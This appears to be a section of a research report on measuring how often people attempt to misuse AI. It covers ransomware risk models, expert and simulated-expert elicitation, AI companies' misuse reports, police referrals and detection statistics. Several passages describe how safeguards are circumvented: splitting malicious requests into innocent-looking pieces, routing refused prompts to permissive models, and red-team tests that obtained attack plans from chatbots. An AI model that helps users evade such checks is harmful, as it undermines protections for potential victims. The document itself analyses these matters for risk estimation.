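Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A rate of 2,500 ransomware attacks a quarter would be 10,000 a year, or one for every 49,000 attempts in the top row. Murray and colleagues assume that about 3,000 people carry out these attacks. If so, 493 million attempts would be about 450 per person per day. That rate measures their software's activity and has little to do with how often people decide to attack.

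Even when attacks are well documented, it can be hard to tell how many attackers were responsible. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck put decoy copies of a medical-records program online. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports more than 1,000 attacks on them in 23 days, all from 12 internet addresses. One person can use several addresses and several people can share one, so there may have been more or fewer than 12 attackers.

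### A model of ransomware without AI

SaferAI, the non-profit that borrowed its approach from nuclear risk assessment, published nine models of cyberattacks in December 2025. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and two concern sabotage of critical infrastructure. Each has the same structure:

damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

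The first two terms together give the attempt rate. Keeping them separate shows whether AI brings in new attackers or leads existing ones to make more attempts. Threat intelligence, police records and security companies' reports provide a baseline for each term, mostly from before criminals used AI widely.

One of the models covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. Each actor is an affiliate, a gang of about ten people with around $1 million that gets its ransomware from a larger group in return for a share of the proceeds. The gang breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals the company's data and encrypts its files. An attempt begins when the gang tries to exploit the flaw on a particular device, so scanning the internet for targets doesn't count.

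No register of gangs exists, so Murray and colleagues started with a guess at the number of affiliates and narrowed it down.

| Who remains | Share kept | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | – | 700 |
| Gangs of about ten people | About a third | 200 |
| Gangs that attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Gangs that both steal and encrypt data | 40% | 32 |
| Gangs that break in through software flaws | 29% | About 10 |

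Murray and colleagues put the range at 1 to 40 gangs. Several steps in the estimate could easily have come out differently. The 700 affiliates belong to only eight ransomware groups, although they think there are about 80 groups, most of them presumably small. Their sources' figures for how often ransomware attacks involve data theft also vary, from 30% to 96%. Replacing the 40% in the table with 90% would give 21 gangs.

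Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts per gang in three ways. First, a gang of ten probably has time for about three attacks a week, or 150 a year. Second, they worked backwards from known successes. If each member succeeds three or four times a year and one attack in ten succeeds, the gang must make about 350 attempts. Third, they assumed that a gang needs one paid ransom a month to stay motivated. Since about 30% of successful attacks lead to payment, that would take 400 attempts a year. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

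The last two calculations are fragile because they depend on the success rate. The model itself uses 6.4% instead of 10%, which would raise the results to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range. But the calculation from known successes may also be far too high. LockBit, once the leading ransomware group, had about 190 affiliates and 2,500 victims in four years, or 3.3 victims per affiliate per year. Murray and colleagues treat this as a figure for one person, but they assume elsewhere that 700 affiliates contain 3,000 people. On that basis a gang of ten would have about eight victims a year and, at a 10% success rate, would make only 77 attempts. (Two convicted LockBit affiliates each carried out four to six successful attacks a year, which supports the higher figure, but people who get caught may be unusually active.)

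Ten gangs making 200 attempts each gives a baseline of 2,000 attempts a year. About 128 succeed, costing the victim $815,000 on average, so the damage is around $100 million a year. As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransoms in the model to cover all ransomware attackers and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024.

This check can't confirm the attempt rate, because victims would pay the same amount if gangs made ten times as many attempts and succeeded a tenth as often. Nuclear engineers know both how often diesel generators had to start and how often they failed to, whereas ransomware analysts have a fair idea of the number of successes but hardly any data on failed attempts. So even for one of the best-documented crimes, analysts partly infer the attempt rate from the success rate.

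### How experts think AI changes the numbers

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, and nine accepted. The nine considered AI systems that could solve progressively harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks. For each term in the model, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and made a second set of estimates.

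The process took so much of the experts' time that SaferAI used it for only one scenario. For the others, it had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists. These simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, and the published figures for gangs and attempts with AI come from them.

| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks |
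|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 2,600 | 4,500 |

Each total is the product of the central values. The totals rise by about 30% with late-2025 AI and more than double with the stronger system, mainly because there are more gangs. But the ranges overlap almost completely, and the uncertainty in the baseline is far larger than the estimated effect of AI.

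The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The baseline chance of getting into a company's network is 60%, so AI can raise it by at most two-thirds, whereas the number of gangs has no such limit. As the AI system became more capable, the experts also disagreed more about quantities, but not about probabilities.

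They disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some thought the hardest part of becoming an affiliate isn't technical. LockBit asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a gang needs a name that victims recognise as a credible threat. Others expected new gangs to reuse old ransomware code instead of becoming affiliates. They also disagreed about whether AI would lead each gang to attempt more attacks. Some pointed out that AI could automate the slowest technical work, while others doubted that gangs would want the attention that many more attacks might bring.

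The simulated experts' probability estimates came within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. The table may therefore understate how many additional attempts the human experts expected. An attempt rate is the product of two quantities, and quantities are where the experts agreed least and the simulation was least reliable.

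In seven of the nine scenarios, late-2025 AI increased the expected damage. The exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, where the simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Some of the decrease is a statistical artefact. The models calculate the mean of a quantity as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With a most likely value of 10 and limits of 1 and 40, the mean is 13.5. If an expert narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10, even though the most likely value hasn't changed. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline's, so the models sometimes showed AI reducing the risk when the experts had expected little change.

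### Objections to multiplying the parts

SaferAI has not yet tested its models against incident data. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain that there is little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI, but add that numerical predictions are easier to check than verbal ones. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly totals hardly change, some part of the model needs revising, though the totals wouldn't show which part.

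A critic on an online forum thought SaferAI should ask experts directly for the total damage they expect. Attacks may multiply once they become profitable, and victims may invest in better defences once they lose more money. A model that estimates each term separately and multiplies them will miss both effects, but an expert estimating the total can allow for them. The critic also suspected that agreement on narrow questions hides disagreement about how to combine the answers.

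SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a single question about total damage may each imagine a different scenario. Separate estimates also show which defences would help most. The researchers conceded that their models treat the terms as independent and the defences as fixed. They hope to compare both approaches.

The critic is probably right that these feedbacks matter. The average ransom that LockBit affiliates received fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the group. The number of active ransomware groups grew from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024. When a market changes this quickly, an attempt rate can be out of date within a year. But estimating only total damage wouldn't help anyone who needs the attempt rate.

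The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and use it fully. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that criminals' use of a tool depends on what it can do and on whether it cuts costs, lets attackers reach many victims at once, is usable by unskilled people, and helps attacks get past existing defences.

Phishing seemed to meet all four conditions. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent emails at almost no cost. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave out free web addresses. If losing free addresses reduced phishing more than free writing increased it, the work of writing emails probably didn't limit the number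 of attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also mention an argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

SaferAI reached a different conclusion using simulated experts. Of the nine scenarios, their estimates showed the largest increase in risk from late-2025 AI in amateur phishing, partly on the grounds that AI could help attackers research individual victims and write to them. Both conclusions could be right, since late-2025 models were much better than those of 2023 and criminals may have taken time to adopt them. Attack totals don't show which attackers used AI, so records from AI companies, such as those on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, are more direct evidence of adoption.

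### Twice as many known flaws

In 2026, AI greatly increased the supply of known software flaws, which attackers need. Each publicly recorded flaw receives an identifier called a CVE. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code for flaws. If a shortage of known flaws had been limiting cyberattacks, attackers should have been exploiting many more of them.

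VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. According to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), the company added 495 flaws to it in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Newly exploited flaws were equal to 1.4% of newly published ones, down from 2.7% in late 2023 and, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 1.9% in early 2025. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. They had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, so these flaws were no more attractive to them than others.

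Cornelißen writes that the share was still about 1.4% in November. That would be 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, far more than the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list in the whole of 2025. To keep the share constant, attackers would have had to start using about 200 new flaws a month after June, compared with about 80 a month before. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that combines several lists, shows no such jump by the end of August, with 674 exploited flaws in eight months, or 84 a month. The November figure may therefore just repeat the one for the first half of the year, in which case the true share has probably fallen.

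The share isn't a good measure. Zero Day Clock declines to calculate it because the number of published flaws is growing partly because more organisations can now issue identifiers. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also attributes some of the surge to changes in reporting. Evidence of exploitation also arrives late. Half of the flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026 had been published more than 80 days earlier, so some of the year's flaws will probably be added later.

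Google's figures, reported by Greig (2026), point to a larger increase. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about two-thirds more per month, nearly matching the growth in published flaws. Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to study security patches and work out how to attack systems that don't have them yet. On the same comparison, the monthly rate in VulnCheck's much longer list rose by only about 12%. The two companies agree that exploitation is increasing but not on how much, so it is unclear whether AI has had a small effect or a large one.

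SaferAI's baseline suggests why the increase could be small. Even before the surge, ransomware gangs were unlikely to run short of victims, because there were millions of small companies and many were slow to install patches. The slow part was the hands-on work inside a victim's network. Additional flaws do not speed up that work, just as fluent emails did not replace the free web addresses. An AI tool that did speed it up could raise the number of attacks much more.

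These figures don't measure attempts, because one exploited flaw may lead to a single attack or to thousands, and a gang with one reliable way in has little need for more. The figures do suggest that analysts shouldn't assume attempts rise in proportion to what AI makes available.

### Why ransomware says little about catastrophe

A high rate of profit-seeking attacks doesn't imply a high rate of catastrophic ones. Ransomware gangs need victims who survive and can pay, and they have reason to avoid attacks that would make them a priority for the police. Someone who wants to cause mass destruction doesn't have these incentives. A change in the average ransom could double or halve the number of ransomware attempts without affecting the number of people who want a catastrophe.

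A ransomware attempt can also take much less time than an attempt at epidemic terrorism. A gang can make 200 attempts a year because many fail quickly. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attacks fail after about one day's work, whereas an attempt at epidemic terrorism, by Righetti's definition, takes at least a month. The 2,000 ransomware attempts in the baseline come from only about 100 people, or 20 attempts each, so this rate per person can't be applied to a project that someone might attempt once in a lifetime.

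In principle, an analyst could estimate how often catastrophic attempts occur by multiplying the number of cyberattacks by the share that aim at catastrophe. If one in 1,000 of the 2,000 attempts did, there would be two a year, compared with one every 500 years if the share were one in a million. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the share, which nobody has measured.

Murray and colleagues describe a related problem with attacks that don't yet happen, such as unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline numbers of actors and attempts are zero, so multiplying them by any estimate of AI's effect still gives zero. An analyst has to estimate the new rate without the kind of baseline that made the ransomware estimate possible.

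Profit-seeking crime could become much more harmful even if no one intends a catastrophe. At SaferAI's workshop, experts discussed "nastier" ransomware that targets healthcare and threatens to harm patients unless someone pays. A count of people with catastrophic intent would leave out the gangs behind such attacks.

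## Misuse detected by AI companies and police

Crime statistics seldom show whether an attacker used AI. The companies that run the models can often see this directly because requests pass through their servers, and some now publish accounts of the misuse they find. Police and researchers have also described a few violent plots in which someone consulted a chatbot. These accounts are the only direct evidence of people trying to misuse AI, rather than an inference from older crimes. But the counts so far are of very different things, which makes it hard to estimate an attempt rate from them.

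### Anthropic's case studies

The most detailed account is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities). The cases include a Russian espionage group, a studio whose dating apps passed off AI personas as people, and a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

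Anthropic writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Because it selects cases this way, it would publish about the same number whether it had found a hundred others or a hundred thousand. Dividing the number of cases by the number of months therefore gives only the rate at which Anthropic publishes case studies.

The five biology cases come closest to the catastrophes that worry people most.

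| Work for which the user wanted help | What worried Anthropic | What suggests a legitimate purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Funding application to alter the chikungunya virus | The work would take place at a military institute and could make the virus more dangerous | Similar research could improve vaccines |
| Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | The virus could have pandemic potential, and the user hid their location | The user worked at a credible institution, and the results could help to spot dangerous natural strains |
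| Funding application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox | A state-associated laboratory planned to use live viruses, and the account belonged to a reseller | The plan was to weaken the virus |
| Catalogue of animal venoms | A state supported the work, and some compounds resembled export-controlled toxins | The stated goal was new painkillers and other medicines |
| Computer redesign of toxins | The user told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports | The user described most of the work as medical |

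Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't assert that they intended harm. It adds that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and it could not determine whether these projects were directed at an attack. The number of biological attempts among the five could therefore be anywhere from zero to five. Even if one belonged to a weapons programme, the programme would probably be a state's, which Righetti's estimate for lone actors leaves out.

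A ban isn't proof of attempted misuse either. Anthropic closed the accounts in the two toxin cases because the users were in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The equivalent annual figure, more than 400, would be a count of research projects rather than misuse attempts.

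Anthropic also suggests that people who openly state a malicious purpose are often unsophisticated, since more capable actors, knowing that companies are watching, disguise their requests as ordinary science. A count of only the cases with obvious intent would therefore consist mostly of people with little chance of success and miss many capable actors.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only some of the accounts it banned in that year. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify what each user was doing.

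Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The score adds these components, whereas a conventional risk formula would multiply them. An inexperienced user with no malicious intent can therefore score highly by accidentally producing a self-spreading attack program. Guru and colleagues meant the score to help defenders choose which cases to look at, and they say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

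The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyberattacks and that their activities are becoming riskier, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could in principle explain the whole change. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 to about 1.3. An unchanged population of users would have produced the same shift if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at finding and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones.

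A rising share also doesn't show that the number of dangerous users rose. If the share went from a third of 300 accounts to 56% of 100 accounts, the number would fall from 100 to 56.

The study is more informative about what people wanted from the model. About 69% of the accounts used it to develop tools such as malware, while 6.5% used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network), so most of the help came during preparation. In SaferAI's ransomware model, an attempt begins only when a gang tries to break into a particular device, so some of these users may never have made an attempt by that definition.

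### OpenAI's threat reports and police referrals

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. That is about two a month. As with Anthropic's case studies, this rate depends partly on how many investigations the company can finish and chooses to publish.

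Most of the networks were doing things far less serious than mass killing. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) lists romance scammers, influence operations and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement among the networks in the February 2026 report. One user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the model refused. Counting refusals helps estimate an attempt rate, because a refused request can still be part of an attempt.

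OpenAI also publishes counts of government requests for user data. In the first half of 2026, it received 620 requests for data other than the content of conversations, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests, according to its *Trust & transparency*. These requests could concern any kind of crime, including ones in which the suspect's use of ChatGPT was only incidental evidence.

OpenAI referred over 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). This was the first such figure, and OpenAI released it on 30 October. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The referral figure is approximate, but OpenAI gave an exact count of its reports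 about child exploitation for the first half of the year, which was 126,597.

More than 200 referrals a quarter would be over 800 a year. If ChatGPT had a billion users, that would be about 0.8 referrals per million users a year, compared with at least 50 homicides per million people a year in the United States. Either few people who commit serious violence discuss it with ChatGPT beforehand, or OpenAI refers few of those who do, but we can't tell which from the referral rate alone.

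The known cases concern violence against individuals. OpenAI linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. OpenAI also linked to a report on a cyberstalking case in Florida. Park Ji-eun (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24, describes what may be the same case, in which a 25-year-old repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and the man later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had said he bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. It is hard to tell how close he was to acting, even with the conversations and a guilty plea.

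OpenAI's rule for referrals has also changed. In August 2025, it allowed a referral when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm" to others (*Helping people when they need it most*). By April 2026, it promised to notify police of an "imminent and credible risk", and described criteria flexible enough to cover users who never mention a target, a method or a date (*Our commitment to community safety*). A more flexible rule can increase referrals even if users' behavior stays the same.

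One disputed case shows how that threshold can affect the count. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the province sued OpenAI in California. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that the company had flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the attack but failed to warn the police. If so, the case would have appeared in a count of flagged conversations but not in a count of referrals.

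### Plots in which attackers used chatbots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in the Netherlands, starts from crimes instead of user accounts. Its *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) examines violent plots in Europe and North America in which someone used a chatbot to help prepare. It excludes the much more common use of AI for propaganda.

The article says that ICCT has identified "at least eleven" plots since the beginning of 2025, but then says that it analyses twelve. The figures needn't conflict, because eleven is a minimum, and the twelfth plot might also be older or meet a slightly different definition. Eleven plots in the 22 months to late October 2026 is about six a year, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 9.7 by the Jeffreys method. Including a twelfth plot would raise the estimate by less than a tenth.

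For comparison, EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of which failed or were foiled, according to *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026). Police there arrested 486 people on suspicion of terrorism. Even if all the plots on ICCT's list had taken place in the EU, they would amount to only about one in seven of the attacks that EU countries record each year.

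ICCT's count is a minimum because it depends on investigators finding the conversations and mentioning them publicly. Even when they do, they may disclose little. In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the possible planning. They have released few other details, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot provided anything useful or whether the plan was serious.

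The count of "AI-assisted plots" could also rise without any increase in violence, because as more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more attackers will have used one too. If police foil 50 plots a year, and the share of plotters who use chatbots grows from 10% to 60%, the count will rise from 5 to 30 while the attempt rate stays the same. To attribute any of the increase to AI, an analyst would also need to count the plots that didn't involve chatbots.

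ICCT also covers only two regions. An al-Qaeda-aligned group reportedly used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*).

The best evidence from elsewhere comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in 2025 and 2026. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They told her that both of the group's main factions used AI to plan attacks, work on weapons, protect their communications and review missions afterwards. Juelich writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the group began using AI years ago.

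Frequent use of AI isn't always effective. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

Juelich found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said it had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. The study is evidence of interest in such weapons, but not of an attempt to build one with AI's help. Juelich also acknowledges limitations, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Accounts from 27 former members of one insurgency can show that such a group uses AI and how, but not how many other groups do.

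Their evidence also shows how much a count depends on its unit. Boko Haram could be counted as one malicious actor, two factions, or thousands of chatbot uses. ICCT would count plots, while an AI company would count accounts.

### Tests of what chatbots will answer

Other widely reported studies test how models respond when researchers pose as attackers. According to Juelich, the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for the US Congress, reported on 18 November 2026 that its staff had obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models and got usable information 32% of the time, according to the German broadcaster DW.

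These tests provide no information about the attempt rate, because researchers sent every request and would have got the same answers if no terrorist had ever used a chatbot. The results belong to the second term of the nuclear formula, the probability that a safeguard fails once an attempt has begun. Even there, they need careful interpretation, because getting a usable answer to one question falls far short of carrying out a successful attack.

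### Why the counts are not rates

The number of published cases depends on much more than the number of attempts:

published cases = attempts × share made with the company's models × share detected × share published

Suppose a company publishes ten cases in a year. If half of all attempts involve its models, and it detects 80% of those and publishes half of what it detects, then there were 50 attempts. If the three shares are instead 20%, 10% and 10%, there were 5,000. No company has published enough to rule out either set of figures.

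The probability of detection is likely the least certain of the three shares. The few people at OpenAI who review disturbing conversations can't keep up with the millions of messages, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Detection also varies with the user's skill. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but Anthropic says its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller, innocent-looking pieces. Some services also promise customers not to keep the content of conversations, so investigators can't read it later.

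Detection also improves over time, which can make a stable problem appear to grow. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons. The public record therefore goes from zero cases to five in 2026, but this shows only that one company began publishing them.

Companies have reasons to publicise cases that make their safeguards look effective, and legal reasons to say little about cases that went badly. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports British Columbia's complaint that OpenAI would not give it the conversations. The Canadian Press (2026), in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reports that the company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents.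 A company may have good legal grounds for such refusals, but outsiders then see only the cases it chooses to release. Terrorism databases have a similar gap because the authorities don't announce every plot they stop.

Accounts don't correspond one-to-one with people either. The Iranian user used 16 separate organisations registered with Anthropic, each with one member. In the third biology case, a single account served more than a dozen customers of a reseller. Criminals also steal access from legitimate businesses, so their activity can appear under an innocent customer's name. Guru and colleagues treat each of their 832 accounts as one actor. If every actor had 16 accounts, there would be only 52 actors, and if every account served 12 people, there would be nearly 10,000. Both extremes are unlikely, but the true number could easily be several times larger or smaller than 832.

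Bans also make offenders harder to count, because banned people return and a company that bans the same person five times may record five offenders in its enforcement figures. After Anthropic shut down the platform behind the chikungunya application in May 2026, its operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities.

People can also move to models that nobody monitors. Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer seeing what they ask. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a mass-surveillance system that ran entirely on local models. Banning the consultant stopped further development with Claude but left the system working. The platform behind the chikungunya application automatically used more permissive models for prompts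 that Claude would refuse.

Such movement means a company's count can fall because its safeguards are good. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and the company detects half of those made with its models. If its share of attempts drops from 80% to 20%, its detections fall from 40 to 10. A reader of its reports would see a 75% improvement, although there would still be 100 attempts a year.

### Screening a billion users

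Rare behaviour would be hard to count even if intent were clear and nobody changed platforms. Imagine a service with a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. An automatic filter catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. They uphold the flags on 80% of the planners and 1% of the other users they review.

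| | Planners | Other users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the filter | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept after human review | 72 | About 100 | 42% |

The filter is extremely accurate, yet more than 99% of the people it flags are innocent, because there are ten million times as many innocent users as planners. This is a strong reason not to report everyone it flags to the police. It also makes the number of flags almost useless for measuring attempts.

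If the number of planners doubled to 200, the filter would catch 180 of them, and total flags would rise from 10,090 to 10,180, or by 0.9%. If the number of planners stayed the same but the filter flagged 1.1 innocent users in 100,000 instead of 1, total flags would rise by about 1,000. A slight change in how people talk about violence, such as after a popular film or a war, could therefore add eleven times as many flags as a doubling in the number of planners.

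The total after human review is more informative. Doubling the number of planners would raise it from 172 to 244 (42%). But if tired or more cautious reviewers wrongly kept 2% of the innocent users instead of 1%, the total would rise to 272 without any new plots. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals is also a total after human review, so interpreting it requires knowing how often the reviewers are wrong.

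The example also assumes that everyone clearly is or isn't a planner. But some people have a fantasy, a grudge or half a plan, or are writing a novel, and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether many of them count as planners.

### What companies would have to publish

A company could turn its counts into a rate if it published a definition of what it counts and applied it every year. If the definition changed, the company could classify one period under both the old and new rules to show how much of any increase came from the change. It would also have to count people as accurately as it could, and report separately how many accounts they used.

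The company would also need to report its number of active users, so that readers could calculate a rate. Two hundred referrals from 500 million users is twice the rate of 200 from a billion. Figures by country would be even better, because readers could compare them with each country's crime statistics.

The share of planners that the company misses is harder to measure. An independent auditor who read a random sample of conversations that the filter did not flag would nearly always find no planners. In the imaginary service above, even a sample of a million users would contain only 0.1 planners on average, and the filter would already have caught most of those. Auditors could instead open test accounts and pose as planners. This would measure how often the filter catches the behaviour that auditors think of, which may be easier to catch than what real attackers do.

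Cases that the police discover independently could provide a rough estimate of how much misuse AI companies catch, if the companies said which of ICCT's twelve plots they had flagged before the arrest or attack. If they had flagged three, the estimate would be 25%, with a plausible range from about 10% to 50%. This would be imprecise, but nothing as good is available now.

Ecologists have long used the same idea to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then return later and catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. Applied to two lists of people, this capture-recapture method gives

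estimated total = number on list A × number on list B / number on both lists

Suppose a company identifies 20 of its users as planners in a year, the police independently identify 15, and six people are on both lists. The company found six of the 15 known to the police, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all planners, there were 20/0.4, or 50, in total. The two lists together contain 29 different people, so about 21 planners were on neither. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 35 to 80 for the total.

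The estimate is sensitive to small mistakes in matching the lists, and to any way in which one list influences the other.

| Situation | Company | Police | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists as first compiled | 20 | 15 | 6 | 50 |
| One match missed because of a false name | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| Three police cases came only from the company's referrals, and the analyst removes them | 20 | 12 | 3 | 80 |

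In the last situation, the police would not have found those three people on their own, so the three cases can't be used to estimate how many planners the company misses. Counting them makes the company look better at detection than it is and lowers the estimated total from 80 to 50. The Florida and Brazilian cases are of this kind, because the authorities learned of them from OpenAI. Tumbler Ridge could be a valid match if the allegations are correct, because OpenAI would have flagged the user and the police would have identified the attacker without its help. Companies would therefore have to publish how the police learned of each case, not just how many cases both knew about. They could do this without naming anyone if an independent body compared the lists.

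Companies and police would both probably miss people who work alone, say nothing online and use an open-weight model, so the method would give too low a total. The total will be too high if police informants mostly discover groups while companies mostly discover solitary users, because the two lists will then have few names in common even if both are fairly complete. With a third source, such as reports from families or schools, analysts could check for some of these patterns.

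The method would work best for common kinds of violence. For attempts at mass killing with a virus, both lists might be empty in most years, and an overlap of zero gives no upper limit on the total. Companies could instead estimate what share of ordinary violent plots they detect and apply it to the rare ones, much as nuclear engineers use the number of cracked pipes to estimate how often pipes break. That would assume that someone planning an epidemic is as easy to catch as someone threatening a former partner, but a person with the skill and patience to plan an epidemic is probably better at hiding.

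## What experts and forecasters estimate

When there are too few cases to count, analysts can ask experts for an estimate. The NRC did this for pipe breaks, but its panel could draw on thousands of reactor-years of experience with pipes. Experts have much less evidence about biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the base rate of sophisticated modern attempts as "effectively zero", so experts have to reason about attacks that nobody has made.

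Most surveys don't ask about attempts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, asked 272 experts in 37 countries how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. A forecast of harm, or of a successful attack, depends on both how often people attempt misuse and what happens after they try.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest survey on AI and biological weapons, which Bridget Williams and colleagues published in 2025. They asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%.

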